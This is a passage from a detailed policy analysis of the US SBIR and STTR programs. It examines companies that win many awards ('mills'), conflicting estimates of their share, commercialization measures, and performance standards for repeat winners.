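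People in the debate often look only at the number of awards. The office of Senator Joni Ernst, who led the push for reform, calls 25 companies "mills" in its summary of her *INNOVATE Act*. It says they received 18 percent of the Department of Defense's award dollars in a decade and that few of their projects led to further business. Bresler and Bresler (2023) calculated the same share in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Defense-Sponsored Innovation Programs*, a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School. One of their 25 companies, Progeny Systems, received $76 million in SBIR and STTR awards from 2012 to 2021 and $875 million in Phase III contracts, more than any other company in the Defense program.

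Mills also differ from frauds, which get money by deliberately misrepresenting facts. GAO reviewed 37 alleged or proven SBIR and STTR fraud schemes that led to legal or administrative action between 2016 and 2023. Companies or individuals misrepresented their eligibility in 23 of them, manipulated bills in 12, and misstated where the work took place in seven, with some schemes involving more than one of these. In one case, an individual and three businesses received more than $1 million from the National Science Foundation, NASA and the Department of Energy for essentially the same work, and hid each agency's awards from the others. Civil settlements over the eight years totaled $34.7 million, which is small for a program that awards more than $4 billion a year, although some fraud probably goes undetected.

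A mill can operate without lying to anyone. If the Navy orders a feasibility study, receives a competent one and never looks at it again, the company has done what it promised. "Waste," which GAO defines as using resources "carelessly, extravagantly, or to no purpose," describes this case better than "fraud," and the Navy deserves at least half the blame.

It is hard to distinguish a mill from a legitimate specialist. NASA officials told GAO that few companies have expertise in heliophysics, the study of the sun and its effects on space, so the same few will probably keep winning awards. Missile defense technology may have no private buyers, however good it is.

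But some firms that win many awards don't specialize. Bresler and Bresler found that Charles River Analytics had won awards for work on ship maintenance, soldiers' career planning, sensors for Navy divers, robotic caregivers and smart fabrics. They doubt that a small company can be at the cutting edge of dozens of unrelated fields, and conclude that these companies' real expertise is in navigating SBIR.

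The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026) offers another explanation. Each heavy winner had, on average, 44 different scientists leading its Defense projects, so such a company may work more like a research institute that houses many small teams and handles their paperwork. One program manager told the review committee that these companies help researchers who might otherwise never apply. That is a reasonable defense of the breadth of these companies' work, but such a company is very different from the startup most people imagine when they hear about SBIR.

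### How a mill can arise in good faith

Proposals get cheaper with practice, which favors experienced companies even when their ideas are no better than a newcomer's. Suppose a Phase I award is worth $60,000 to a company after the cost of the work, counting the chance of a later Phase II award. If every applicant has a 17 percent chance of winning, an application is worth $10,200 on average. A newcomer has to learn the rules and set up its accounts, so its application costs $15,000 and it would lose money on average. An experienced company reuses much of its old paperwork and spends $5,000, for an average gain of $5,200 per application. If it submits 100 applications a year, it can expect 17 awards.

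Representatives of four companies that had won many awards told GAO that defense work also involves high overheads for auditing and cybersecurity, which a company can spread across many projects.

Agency staff also have reasons to choose companies they know. Officials at several agencies told GAO that companies that win many awards understand what the government needs and already have the laboratories and equipment. Bresler and Bresler argue that the Department of Defense judges its SBIR managers mainly on whether they spend the required amount and whether companies follow the rules. A company that always delivers its reports on time is then a safe choice, especially for a manager with a quota to meet by the end of the year. Schönander writes that in such an environment, making a risky award could hurt a manager's career, while making a boring one would not.

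Reviewers' familiarity with frequent winners can't fully explain those companies' success. According to the National Academies, reviewers at one or more defense offices see proposals without the company's name, address or record of past awards. The committee concluded that frequent winners succeed on merit. However, it did not report how these companies do at those offices compared with others, and a company skilled at writing proposals could still have an advantage when its name is hidden.

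A company that finishes a Phase II project can apply for another Phase I award instead of looking for someone to buy the result. It already knows how to win awards, and finding a buyer is difficult. The official who supervised the project usually has no budget for a follow-on contract, according to Bresler and Bresler. Department of Defense officials told GAO that the department often declines to buy the results of successful projects because its needs or budgets have changed. A company can therefore build up a long record of unused projects even if each one was good when it started.

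### How much of the program heavy winners take

Published estimates vary widely. The Small Business Technology Council (SBTC), a trade group that opposes limits on awards, counters the 18 percent figure with one of 8.6 percent. Schönander puts the share at a quarter, and an article in War on the Rocks, a defense website, puts it at 15 percent.

| Share | Recipients | Share of what | Years | Source |
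|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 70 companies | Defense awards | 2010–24 | Schönander |
| 18 percent | 25 companies | Defense award dollars | 2012–21 | Bresler and Bresler |
| 15 percent | 25 companies | Defense award dollars | 2005–24 | War on the Rocks |
| 11 percent | 22 companies | Phase II awards, all agencies | 2011–20 | GAO |
| 8.6 percent | 25 companies | Award dollars, all agencies | 2019–23 | SBTC |
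| 6 percent | Companies already above a legal threshold | Defense Phase II awards | 2012–23 | National Academies |

The heavy winners' share depends most on which agencies are counted. They get most of their awards from the Department of Defense, which has about half of all SBIR and STTR money, so their share is much smaller when the other agencies are included. The period matters too. Senator Markey's *SBIR and STTR Claims vs. Facts* cites department data in which the top companies' share of its awards fell from 16 percent in 2020 to 12 percent in 2024. If they received about 14 percent of Defense money in those years, that would be about 7 percent of all SBIR and STTR money, and awards from other agencies could account for most of the gap between that and 8.6 percent. The two figures that the opposing sides quote are therefore compatible.

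Schönander's figure of a quarter is higher mainly because he counts 70 companies instead of 25. He describes it as a quarter of all SBIR awards, but it must be a quarter of Department of Defense awards, the only ones his chart covers. The 70 companies won 11,971 awards, which is a quarter of about 48,000, but all agencies together made almost 59,000 awards between 2011 and 2020 alone, according to GAO.

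The National Academies' figure is so low because of its threshold for counting a company as experienced. GAO counted every Phase II award between 2011 and 2020 to companies that won at least 50 in that decade, and found that they received 17 percent of Defense's Phase II awards. The National Academies used the definition in a 2022 law, which counts a company as experienced in a given year only if it won more than 50 Phase II awards in the ten-year window that ended two years before that year began. If a new company wins ten Phase II awards a year for ten years, GAO's method counts all 100, while the legal definition counts only the 20 from the last two years.

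If the threshold is low enough, almost every company with an award can count as a heavy winner. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Strengthening the Economic Promise of SBIR and STTR* cites an SSTI analysis in which 58.5 percent of Phase I awards from 2009 to 2019 went to companies that had won two or more. Many of those companies must have won only a handful.

GAO also calculated a standard index of market concentration, which runs from near zero to 10,000. SBIR scored 11, and GAO concluded that the program was competitive. The index is designed to detect markets that a few sellers control, so the low score offers limited reassurance. Even a program divided equally among 100 companies would score only 100.

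### Which agencies fund them

The 22 companies in GAO's study won three-quarters of their Phase II awards from the Department of Defense. Their share of each agency's awards varied widely.

| Agency | Phase II awards to the 22 companies, 2011–20 | Awards from conventional topics, 2019–21 | Limits per company, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | 26 percent | 100 percent | None |
| Transportation | 23 percent | 100 percent | None |
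| Defense | 17 percent | 69 percent | None |
| Energy | 12 percent | 92 percent | 10 proposals per Phase I call |
| Commerce | 10 percent | 58 percent | None |
| NASA | 10 percent | 100 percent | 10 proposals and 5 Phase I SBIR awards per call |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 6 percent | 100 percent | 1 proposal per call |
| Agriculture | 3 percent | 0 percent | 2 Phase I awards a year |
| Health and Human Services | 2 percent | 29 percent | None |
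| Education | 1 percent | 5 percent | None |
| National Science Foundation | 0 percent | 0 percent | 1 Phase I proposal per call |

The type of topic and the presence of limits both seem to affect the share of awards that heavy winners take. Homeland Security, Transportation, NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency used only conventional topics. Heavy winners took about a quarter of the awards at the two of these agencies without limits, and 6 to 10 percent at the two with limits. Education and Health and Human Services have no limits, yet heavy winners won almost no awards there. Most of those two agencies' awards came from open topics, where knowing an agency's particular needs is less of an advantage.

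Eleven agencies are too few to distinguish these explanations from others. For example, firms that win many awards may do little medical or educational research. Some of the percentages also come from very few awards (46 at Homeland Security and one at Education).

It is also hard to tell why the Air Force and Army rely less on experienced companies than they used to. The National Academies attribute the change at the Air Force to its open topics. Companies that meet the legal definition of experienced saw their share of Air Force Phase I awards fall from 12.7 percent to 6.4 percent between 2012 and 2023. But their share at the Army fell almost as steeply, from 16.7 percent to 9.1 percent, although 98 percent of Army awards from 2019 to 2021 still came from conventional topics.

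### GAO's comparison: results per award

Congress asked GAO to find out whether companies that win many awards do better or worse than other companies. GAO divided all companies that won a Phase II award between 2011 and 2020 into three groups.

| Phase II awards won | Companies | Median employees | Phase II awards that led to a patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 22 | 161 | 3.4 percent |
| 16 to 49 | 126 | 47 | 5.1 percent |
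| 1 to 15 | 6,717 | 6 | 4.2 percent |

The heavy winners had the lowest patent rate, but only slightly. If they had matched the smallest companies' rate, about 18 more of their 2,266 awards would have led to a patent over the decade. The middle group had the highest rate, so patenting does not fall steadily as companies win more awards.

Patents may also be a poor measure of these companies' work. The ban on sharing a company's SBIR data with rivals lasts 20 years, but it no longer covers anything the company publishes in a patent. A company that sells mainly to the military may reasonably decide not to patent its work.

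Heavy winners also reported lower total sales and investment per dollar of Phase II money than the middle group, with less from private sources and more from the Department of Defense. (Companies with fewer than 16 awards don't have to report these figures.) Some of this difference is to be expected, since 10 of the 22 companies develop technology mainly for military use. Officials at six agencies told GAO that heavy winners helped meet their research needs, but offered no measurements to support this.

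GAO concluded that heavy winners performed "below or similarly to" other companies on average. This is mild criticism, but SBIR's advocates would presumably want companies with 161 employees and decades of experience to do better than companies with six employees.

### The CSIS comparison: results per company

CSIS's *Are SBIR "Mills" Truly a Problem?* (2026) reaches a much more favorable conclusion. Jacob Schwandt and Jerry McGinn, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, linked public records for all 10,280 companies that have won SBIR awards from the Department of Defense since 1983. They compared the 69 companies with at least 50 Phase II awards to those with three to nine awards.

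| | Heavy winners | Companies with 3 to 9 awards |
|---|---|---|
| Won a defense contract outside SBIR within five years of first award | 71 percent | 44 percent |
| Produced a patent within five years of an award | 55 percent | 30 percent |
| Raised venture-style investment within five years of an award | About 5 percent | About 10 percent |
| Defense contract dollars outside SBIR per SBIR dollar, median company | 50 cents | 16 cents |

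On patents, Schwandt and McGinn note that the ranking reverses depending on whether one counts per company or per dollar. An example with GAO's patent rates shows why. Suppose that ten companies win 50 awards each and another 100 companies win five each, so that both groups have 500 awards, and that every award costs $1 million. If each award has the same chance of leading to a patent as any other in its group, independently of the rest, then for a company with n awards:

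chance of at least one patent = 1 − (1 − chance per award)ⁿ

| | 10 companies with 50 awards each | 100 companies with 5 awards each |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the government | $500 million | $500 million |
| Chance that an award leads to a patent | 3.4 percent | 4.2 percent |
| Awards that lead to a patent | 17 | 21 |
| Companies with at least one patent | 82 percent | 19 percent |

Heavy winners look four times as good per company as firms with fewer awards, but the government gets fewer patents from them for the same money. They look better per company only because each has 50 chances to succeed instead of five. An agency deciding where to spend its next million dollars should therefore compare results per dollar. The per-company figures are more useful for learning what sort of companies heavy winners are, and they show that most have customers or patents.

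Another problem with the figures for defense contracts is that many heavy winners were already defense contractors. Schwandt and McGinn report that 59 percent held a defense contract of at least $50,000 before their first recorded SBIR award, at least twice the rate among companies with three to nine awards. That rate was therefore at most about 30 percent, so heavy winners already led by at least 29 percentage points. In the five years after the first award, they led by 27 points. Heavy winners also led in patents, by at least 27 points before the first award and 25 afterwards.

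This check is rough because the periods before and after the first award differ in length, but it gives no sign that SBIR made these companies better contractors or inventors relative to the others. They seem to have been unusually capable before the program funded them many times. That is good evidence against the claim that they have no real business, but it gives little reason to think they need the subsidy.

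The median of 50 cents is better evidence in favor of heavy winners, because it accounts for how much SBIR money each company received. It also supports the critics' claim that heavy winners depend on SBIR, since a company that earns 50 cents elsewhere in the department for every SBIR dollar gets two-thirds of its defense income from SBIR. But by the same calculation, the median company with three to nine awards depends on SBIR more, for 86 percent of its defense income.

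### The National Academies' defense of repeat winners

The National Academies' review of the Defense program also found that companies with more than 50 Phase I awards were more likely than other awardees to obtain patents, private investment and defense procurement contracts. These results are again per company, so some of the advantage comes from having more chances. The finding on private investment conflicts with Schwandt and McGinn's, possibly because the two studies cover different periods and define frequent winners differently.

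The committee's other evidence is how often Phase I projects lead to Phase II. Between 2012 and 2018 the rate was about 60 percent for experienced companies and 45 to 50 percent for the rest. Markey cites a similar rate, 62 percent, for the 25 biggest winners, in reply to the accusation that they produce only "white papers." A high rate shows that the companies satisfy the agency and go on to build things. But a Phase II award is more SBIR money, often from the same office, so the rate can't show that anyone outside the program wants the result. A grant mill that was good at winning awards would also have a high rate.

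The committee also argued that heavy winners spread research money to states with little venture capital. New Hampshire is a good example, since a single company won 39 percent of the state's Defense Phase I awards in 2019 and 2020. But the second-highest share, 37 percent, was in Massachusetts, which has never lacked venture capital.

Cohen, Feldman and Stern argue more generally, in Issues in Science and Technology, that repeated awards are what one would expect of a company that is building up rare skills. They accept that dependence on the program may be worth examining in some cases. An agency may well want to keep experienced engineering firms available for problems it can't yet foresee, but it could also pay for them openly from its ordinary research budget, where they would compete with larger contractors and universities.

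### What the Naval Postgraduate School paper found

Schönander cites a paper by Bresler and Bresler as evidence that many firms that win many awards fail at the program's central task. Bresler and Bresler found "no consistent relationship" between a company's SBIR funding and how much of its technology reached the military, and only nine of the 25 biggest winners were among the top earners of Phase III contracts.

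Nine top earners among the 25 is a lot. Bresler and Bresler define "top earners" as the top tenth of the 748 companies that won any Phase III money, or about 75 companies. The Defense program funded 4,703 companies in that period, so these 75 are the top 1.6 percent. If SBIR funding were unrelated to Phase III contracts, one would expect fewer than one of the 25 to be among them. All 25 won some Phase III money, compared with 16 percent of companies overall.

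One would expect companies with far more SBIR money to have more Phase III contracts. Readers can also use the paper's data to compare the contracts with the funding.

| Defense contract dollars per dollar of SBIR and STTR awards, 2012–21 | 25 biggest winners | All other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Phase III contracts | $0.75 | $0.79 |
| Phase III and other direct contracts | $1.80 | $5.18 |
| Phase III, other direct contracts and subcontracts | $2.65 | $10.44 |

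On Phase III contracts alone, the two groups are almost equal. On the broadest measure, heavy winners earned only a quarter as much per SBIR dollar as the others. Supporters of the heavy winners often answer critics with a figure from Incumetrics' *Strategic Options for the DOD SBIR Program* (2025), a consultant's study on SBTC's website, which reports that the top 25 brought in more than $2.50 of defense work for each SBIR dollar. That agrees with the $2.65 above, but it is much less impressive next to the other firms' $10.44.

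The broader measures are unreliable, though, because Bresler and Bresler could not tell which contracts were related to SBIR. The measures include all the later defense business of a large engineering company that once won a $100,000 award, and a few such companies could raise the average for the whole group. Schwandt and McGinn looked at the median company instead, which may be why they found heavy winners ahead. Phase III contracts are the better measure because they have to build on SBIR work, although agencies don't always label them correctly.

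The average for the 25 firms also depends heavily on one firm, Progeny Systems, which earned half of their Phase III money. The other 24 together earned 39 cents in Phase III money per SBIR dollar.

### How much of the charge survives

As a group, heavy winners do produce something useful. On Bresler and Bresler's broadest measure, 13 of the 25 companies earned more from other defense work than from SBIR. Eight earned less than 55 cents from other defense work per SBIR dollar, and these look most like mills. They received about $780 million over the ten years, which is 6 percent of the department's SBIR and STTR awards and a third of the $2.3 billion that Ernst's office attributes to mills. The true amount going to mills could be smaller, because the data leave out sales to private customers and other agencies, or larger, because some of the other 17 companies' contracts probably had nothing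 to do with their SBIR projects.

The charge that these firms depend on government money is better supported, but such dependence is not always a fault. A company that makes parts for submarines has one customer, and Markey points out that some large defense contractors also get 70 percent of their revenue from the government. But those contractors mostly sell things the government has decided to use. A company that still gets most of its income from feasibility studies and prototypes after 20 years has not shown that anyone needs what it develops.

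Critics also say that heavy winners crowd out newcomers. Markey replies that around 30 percent of awards go to new entrants each year, and about 20 percent at the Department of Defense. These figures show that newcomers can win awards, but not whether the applicants that heavy winners displace would have done more with the money.

None of the comparisons of heavy winners measures whether an award would do more for a newer company. The nearest evidence is from the Department of Energy, where Howell found that an award does less for a company the more awards it has already won. If the same is true at the Department of Defense, the department could get more from SBIR by giving some of the heavy winners' awards to newer companies, even if the heavy winners do competent work.

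## What reaches the market or the agency, and how well it is measured

Commercialization is one of SBIR's legal goals, but the official definition is very broad. The Small Business Administration's directive, which the National Academies quote in their review of the Defense program, covers developing and delivering anything "for sale to or use by the Federal Government or commercial markets." It sets no minimum, so a company that sells a single sensor has commercialized it.

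### What counts as success at each agency

Each agency looks for signs of success that suit its own mission. The table draws on the summary by Cohen, Feldman and Stern in Issues in Science and Technology.

| Agency | Typical signs of success |
|---|---|
| Defense | More research contracts, a Phase III contract, or a part in a larger contractor's system |
| National Institutes of Health | Clinical trials, or clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
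| Energy | An energy technology in use, or related inventions by others |
| National Science Foundation | Venture capital, growth, sale of the company, or a stock market listing |
| NASA | Use in a spacecraft or another federal system |

The Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation can judge the same project differently. If the Navy buys sixty of the corrosion sensors and nobody else wants any, the Department of Defense can call the project a success because Navy crews use the sensor. The National Science Foundation would call it a failure because it hopes its companies will attract investors and grow. If the company had instead attracted investors and grown but never sold anything to the government, both judgments would be reversed.

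The National Academies point out that even a failed prototype can help the Department of Defense by steering it away from a technology that doesn't work. But nobody can count the money this saves, and one could defend any failed project this way.

Another measure is how close a technology is to being ready. Technology readiness levels run from 1, an idea, to 9, successful use, and NASA requires level 6 before a technology can fly on a mission. About 70 percent of NASA's SBIR projects start at level 3 or 4 and finish somewhere between 4 and 6. The National Academies cite an estimate that moving even a component from level 3 to level 6 takes about $20 million and five years. That is roughly ten times the usual limit for a Phase II award, so most projects will need much more money from other sources before anyone can use the result. The committee could not track this progress at the Department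 of Defense, which doesn't record the levels consistently.

### Phase III contracts and other defense business

Two sets of figures on the Defense program appear to conflict. Senator Ernst's office, in its analysis of the *INNOVATE Act of 2025* (2025), says only 16 percent of the department's SBIR companies won Phase III awards between fiscal 2012 and 2021, and only 6 percent received more money from Phase III than from Phases I and II. The National Academies report that Defense awardees received more than four dollars of other defense funding for every dollar of SBIR and STTR money.

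Both can be right, because the percentages come from Bresler and Bresler, whose data also produce a ratio of more than four to one. They studied 4,703 companies that received $13.1 billion in Phase I and II awards, and counted the companies' later defense business in three ways, each broader than the last.

| Business counted | Companies with any | Companies that earned more than their awards | Total | Per award dollar |
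|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase III contracts | 16 percent | 6 percent | $10.3 billion | $0.78 |
| Phase III and other direct defense contracts | 58 percent | 29 percent | $60.0 billion | $4.57 |
| Phase III, other direct contracts and subcontracts | 63 percent | 36 percent | $118.7 billion | $9.05 |

The National Academies counted $59.2 billion of other defense contracts and $13.5 billion of awards from 2012 to 2020, or $4.39 per award dollar, close to the figure in the second row. The 16 and 6 percent figures cover only contracts that the department labeled Phase III, while the four-to-one ratio covers nearly all of the companies' other direct business with the department. Because the percentages are shares of companies, a few companies with very large contracts can raise the dollar ratio without much affecting the percentages. In the second row, companies as a group earned $4.57 per award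 dollar, but fewer than a third earned more than they had received in awards.

The 16 percent probably understates how often the military uses SBIR technology. Contracting offices often fail to label Phase III contracts, and technology can also reach the military through a subcontract or the sale of a company. The National Academies found that other firms bought 567 Defense awardees between 1990 and 2022, about 4 percent of the total, and that major defense contractors bought 95 of them. Bresler and Bresler also stopped counting in 2021, so a company that won its first award in 2020 had little time to win a Phase III contract.

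However, a Phase III contract doesn't prove that anyone uses the technology, because it can pay for more research. An earlier National Academies study of the Defense program lists several forms of Phase III, including research money added to a Phase II contract, production contracts, sales to large contractors and private investment.

The test behind the 6 percent is also strange for technology the government needs in small numbers. If the Navy spent $2 million developing the corrosion sensor and $1.5 million buying all the units it needed, the company would be among the 94 percent that failed the test.

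The four-to-one ratio is too generous because it includes contracts unrelated to SBIR. The National Academies also warn against reading it as a return on investment, since the $59.2 billion is money the department spent rather than money it earned. They argue the department would not have spent so much on these companies unless it valued their work. That seems right, but it doesn't show that SBIR made the companies valuable. In the Air Force study, conventional awards did not increase later defense contracts.

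The committee also compared awardees with more than 34,000 other companies that did research for the federal government. Awardees were about 20 percentage points more likely to win other defense contracts. But the comparison group includes companies that work for civilian agencies and may never have wanted defense work, so there would probably be a gap even if the awards had no effect.

The National Academies report that 85 percent of the awardees that won other defense contracts won them for further research, and that only 15 percent of companies won procurement contracts, under which the department buys goods or other services. (The 15 percent could be a share of all awardees or only of those with other defense contracts.) The Academies suggest that the low procurement share may reflect how long military equipment takes to develop. Even so, the ratio is poor evidence that SBIR technology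 reaches troops.

It is also hard to say what a good result would be, and nobody seems to have calculated a similar ratio for the department's other research programs. Bresler and Bresler criticize how the program works but decline to call it a failure on the basis of these rates alone. They write that if every project produced something usable, the program would be taking too few risks.

### Drugs and medical devices

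About a third of NIH awardees have received a trademark or FDA clearance for a drug or device after winning an award, according to Cohen, Feldman and Stern. Clearance allows a company to sell a medical product, whereas a trademark protects a name or logo, so the combined figure doesn't show how many companies have a product that doctors use.

The claims about drugs are more impressive. SBTC's *Analysis of SBIR STTR Supported Drugs Medical Devices 1996 2020* (2025) reports that SBIR and STTR companies generated 12 percent of all new drugs approved and 16 percent of those that received priority review, and that three of the drugs are among the world's 25 best-selling.

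But these figures link drugs to companies, not to particular awards. A company might have spent its award on a diagnostic test and developed its best-selling drug with investors' money. The National Academies, whose research supplied the list of drugs, accept that it is hard to prove the awards affected the companies' ability to produce the drugs.

SBTC could find public revenue figures for only 21 of the 103 drugs on the list. If big sellers are more likely than obscure drugs to have public figures, the average for those 21 will be well above the average for all 103.

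### How a few winners distort the average

The National Academies say that SBIR and STTR were important to the early success of Qualcomm, which became a giant of the mobile phone industry, and of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. One such company can outweigh thousands of others in any calculation of the program's returns.

In an invented example, an agency funds 1,000 projects at $1 million each. Six hundred sell nothing, 399 sell $1 million each, and one sells $5 billion. Average sales are $5.4 million, although most projects sell nothing. A random survey of 200 projects has a four in five chance of missing the $5 billion project, in which case average sales in the survey will be about $400,000. If the survey includes that project, the average will be about $25 million, so two careful surveys of the same program could differ by a factor of more than 60.

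The program could still be an excellent investment if its one winner needed the award to succeed. If the winner would have succeeded anyway, the awards added at most about $400,000 of sales per project, which is less than they cost.

Real Phase III money is also very concentrated. The top 42 companies, fewer than 1 percent of the 4,703 in the program, received more than half of it. Bresler and Bresler give the rank and Phase III income of only 25 companies, but the income of those ranked between them can be estimated. For example, the company ranked sixth received $297 million, so each of the five above it must have received at least as much.

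| Phase III money, fiscal 2012–21 | Average company | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,703 companies | $2.2 million | Nothing |
| The 748 companies with any | $13.7 million | Between $0.6 million and $3.6 million |

More than 80 percent of the companies that won any Phase III money received less than the $13.7 million average.

Survey-based estimates of how many projects sell something are more encouraging. In *The Small Business Innovation Research Program*, Link and Scott (2012) estimated that a Phase II project had an almost 50 percent chance of reaching the market. They used a 2005 survey of projects that five agencies had funded between 1992 and 2001. Their estimate is much higher than 16 percent partly because it counts sales to anyone and partly because it leaves out projects that ended after Phase I. It doesn't show how much each project sold.

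The survey went to more than 6,000 projects, and Link and Scott analyzed 1,878 of them, all at companies that replied. Companies that had gone out of business could not reply, so the true rate was probably lower.

Link and Scott also estimated that the awards added an average of more than 25 employees per company in the long run. As with the early winners Lerner studied, that average may not represent a typical company well.

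### What companies don't report

Companies must report the commercial results of their past awards to the Small Business Administration at specific points, which should in principle make surveys unnecessary. But GAO reviewed awards from fiscal 2019 to 2024 and reported in September 2026 that companies had submitted the required data for less than half of their earlier awards. Some agencies don't tell applicants about the requirement or don't check whether they have met it.

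Getting more companies to report would not be enough. Officials at the Small Business Administration told GAO that they would not consider the data reliable unless someone verified them. One option they identified was to use revenue data from the Internal Revenue Service.

So many reports are missing that the database can't show even roughly what share of awards lead to sales. Suppose companies report on 45 percent of awards, and 40 percent of those led to sales. The true rate could then be anywhere from 18 percent, if none of the unreported awards led to sales, to 73 percent, if all of them did.

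The missing reports could bias the results in either direction. A company that wants another award has a reason to report its successes, but one that has succeeded and left the program has little reason to report anything.

Comparing the results of open and conventional topics is even harder, because agencies use those labels inconsistently. GAO warned in 2025 that this could make it harder for the Small Business Administration to assess each type of topic. It recommended that the agency write formal definitions, and the agency agreed. For now, a government-wide comparison would have to rely on inconsistent labels and incomplete results. The Air Force study avoids both problems because it compares topics within one agency and takes its results from records of contracts, patents and investments.

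Much of the other evidence on SBIR doesn't depend on the database either, though it has weaknesses of its own.

| Claim | Where the data come from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and investment that companies attribute to their awards | Companies' reports to the Small Business Administration | Missing for more than half of awards, and unverified |
| Almost half of Phase II projects reach the market | 2005 survey | Companies' own answers, from those that replied |
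| 16 percent of Defense companies won Phase III contracts | Federal contract records | Agencies often omit the label |
| Over four dollars of other defense funding per award dollar | Federal spending records | Includes unrelated contracts |
| A third of NIH awardees have a trademark or FDA clearance | FDA and trademark records | Combines two very different outcomes |
| Early Energy awards roughly double the chance of venture capital | The department's rankings and investment records | Applies mainly to companies near the cutoff |

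GAO's findings most weaken the claims in the first row, such as comparisons of sales between heavy winners and other companies. Anyone who uses the database alone to argue that SBIR's commercial results have improved or worsened is relying on figures that the agency in charge of it doesn't trust.

Public records are more reliable, but they rarely connect a result to a particular award. Inventors must disclose federal support when they apply for a patent. The National Academies found that companies with Phase II awards from the Department of Defense produced 17,001 patents after winning the awards, but only 271 of the patents acknowledged SBIR or STTR money from the department. The others may have come from unrelated work, or the companies may have left out the acknowledgment.

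Large defense contractors cited 8.5 percent of the 271 patents, compared with 3 percent of the same companies' patents that acknowledged no federal money. This suggests that SBIR research influences bigger firms, but the 8.5 percent is only 23 patents. Tax records could confirm a company's total revenue, but not how much of it came from an SBIR project.

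## Whether performance standards, caps and matching funds raise quality

The Small Business Administration (SBA) uses data on SBIR's results every year to decide which companies may keep applying freely, even though the data are poor. Congress introduced performance standards for companies with many awards in 2011 and raised them in 2022. In 2026 it told agencies to limit how many proposals each company can submit, and created very large awards that companies must match with other money. All of these rules can exclude applicants, but they raise quality only if the excluded companies and projects are worse than the ones that replace them.

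### The two performance standards

One standard is based on the ratio of a company's Phase II awards to its Phase I awards. The other, the commercialization standard, is based mainly on sales and investment resulting from the company's SBIR and STTR work. Each has a minimum level and a higher level for companies with more awards, according to GAO's 2024 review.

| Standard | Companies it covers | Requirement | Penalty, for one year |
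|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum ratio | 21 or more Phase I awards in five years | One Phase II award for every four Phase I awards | No new Phase I proposals |
| Raised ratio | 51 or more Phase I awards in five years | One for every two | At most 20 new awards from each agency |
| Minimum commercialization | 16 or more Phase II awards in ten years | Enough sales, investment or patents | No new Phase I proposals |
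| Raised commercialization | 51 to 100 Phase II awards in ten years | $250,000 of sales and investment per Phase II award | At most 20 new awards from each agency |
| Raised commercialization, upper tier | 101 or more Phase II awards in ten years | $450,000 per Phase II award | At most 20 new awards from each agency |

(The penalties also cover awards that let a company skip Phase I because it has already done equivalent work with other money.)

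The ratio counts a further SBIR award as success. It penalizes companies whose feasibility studies don't lead to Phase II awards, but a company can meet it even if no one outside the program wants its work. The required ratio of one Phase II award for every two Phase I awards is also roughly the program-wide average, and heavy winners at the Department of Defense have usually exceeded it.

The commercialization standard comes closer to measuring use, because customers or investors have to pay, but it isn't very demanding. GAO's 22 heavy winners received an average of $1.1 million per Phase II award, so even the upper tier requires only about 40 cents of sales and investment per dollar of Phase II money. The standard can also penalize a company for a successful project if the military's plans change and it declines to buy the result.

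### One company under the raised standards

Suppose SBA assessed a company in fiscal 2023. It had won 100 Phase I awards from 2017 to 2021, all from the Department of Defense, and 45 Phase II awards from 2018 to 2022. SBA starts the second period a year later to give projects time to progress. The company's ratio of Phase II to Phase I awards is 0.45, which is above the minimum of 0.25 but below the raised standard of 0.50.

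The company also won 90 Phase II awards from 2011 to 2020 and reports $18 million of sales and investment from them, or $200,000 per award. The raised standard requires $250,000 per award, so the company fails that too.

The penalty is a limit of 20 new awards from each agency for a year. The company has been winning 20 a year from the Department of Defense, so the limit would not reduce those awards. It could win another 20 from the Department of Health and Human Services, which had no cap of its own at the time.

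If it wanted to pass anyway, it could have done so without doing better research:

- It could have skipped its 12 riskiest Phase I projects, only one of which led to a Phase II award. That would leave 44 Phase II awards and 88 Phase I awards, a ratio of exactly 0.50, with one prototype fewer.
- It could have won a second Phase II award for five projects that already had one. SBA doesn't check which Phase I project each Phase II award came from, as the National Academies point out, so the ratio would rise to 0.50 with no more projects reaching Phase II.
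- It could have earned another $4.5 million from its one best-selling product. The standard is an average, so nobody has to use the results of the other 89 awards.

The tiers also give companies a reason to stop at 100 Phase II awards, because the 101st raises the sales and investment a company needs from $25 million to $45.5 million.

Companies could realistically respond by avoiding risky projects. Five of the ten companies that GAO interviewed said they could meet the ratio by focusing on lower-risk ideas, and two more said they could move to agencies that give more Phase II awards. A shift to lower-risk ideas would be a bad result for a program whose economic justification is that it funds promising projects too risky for private investors.

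### What happened when SBA applied them

Six companies failed the raised standards in fiscal 2023, the first year the standards were in effect. Two failed only the ratio standard, two failed only the commercialization standard, and two failed both.

The penalty probably made little difference to most of them. Three may no longer have qualified for SBIR for other reasons, and a fourth told GAO that it had not planned to seek more than 20 Phase I awards from any one agency. Only the other two had recently been winning more than 20 a year, both from the Department of Defense.

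GAO also calculated what would have happened if the raised ratio had applied from 2017 to 2021. Nine companies would have failed at least once, and five of them would have lost a total of 165 awards worth $27.5 million, or 0.6 percent of the Phase I money all agencies awarded in those years. The loss might have been smaller, because GAO assumed that companies would not have adapted and that the Department of Defense would not have asked SBA for waivers, which the law allows.

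The National Academies object that the 2022 rules burden the whole Defense program to police very few companies. Each year from 2012 to 2023, between 8 and 19 companies with Defense awards had enough Phase I awards to fall under the raised ratio. A rule for so few companies could still be worthwhile, since heavy winners receive a sizable share of the money, but a rule that rarely changes who gets an award can't do much for quality.

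In September 2026, SBA proposed a tougher test that would require companies to earn a minimum share of their revenue outside SBIR and STTR, averaged over three years. The minimum would be 33 percent for the fiscal 2027 assessment and 50 percent after that. According to Granted's *SBA Just Proposed Killing the SBIR Benchmark* (2026), the test would cover companies with more than 25 Phase II awards in five years and replace the current dollar threshold. Coughter of SSTI writes that companies that failed would be unable to apply for new Phase I awards for a year, and SBA planned to start using the test on November 15, 2026.

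This could affect many more companies. By Schönander's figures, the average multiple-award winner at the Department of Defense earns 44 percent of its revenue outside SBIR, which would pass in 2027 and fail in 2028. But the test measures dependence on the program, which is only loosely related to quality. A company with excellent missile defense research and no other business would fail. A company with $10 million of SBIR revenue would eventually need another $10 million to pass, which could come from Phase III contracts or from government engineering work unrelated to its SBIR projects.

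### Caps on proposals and awards

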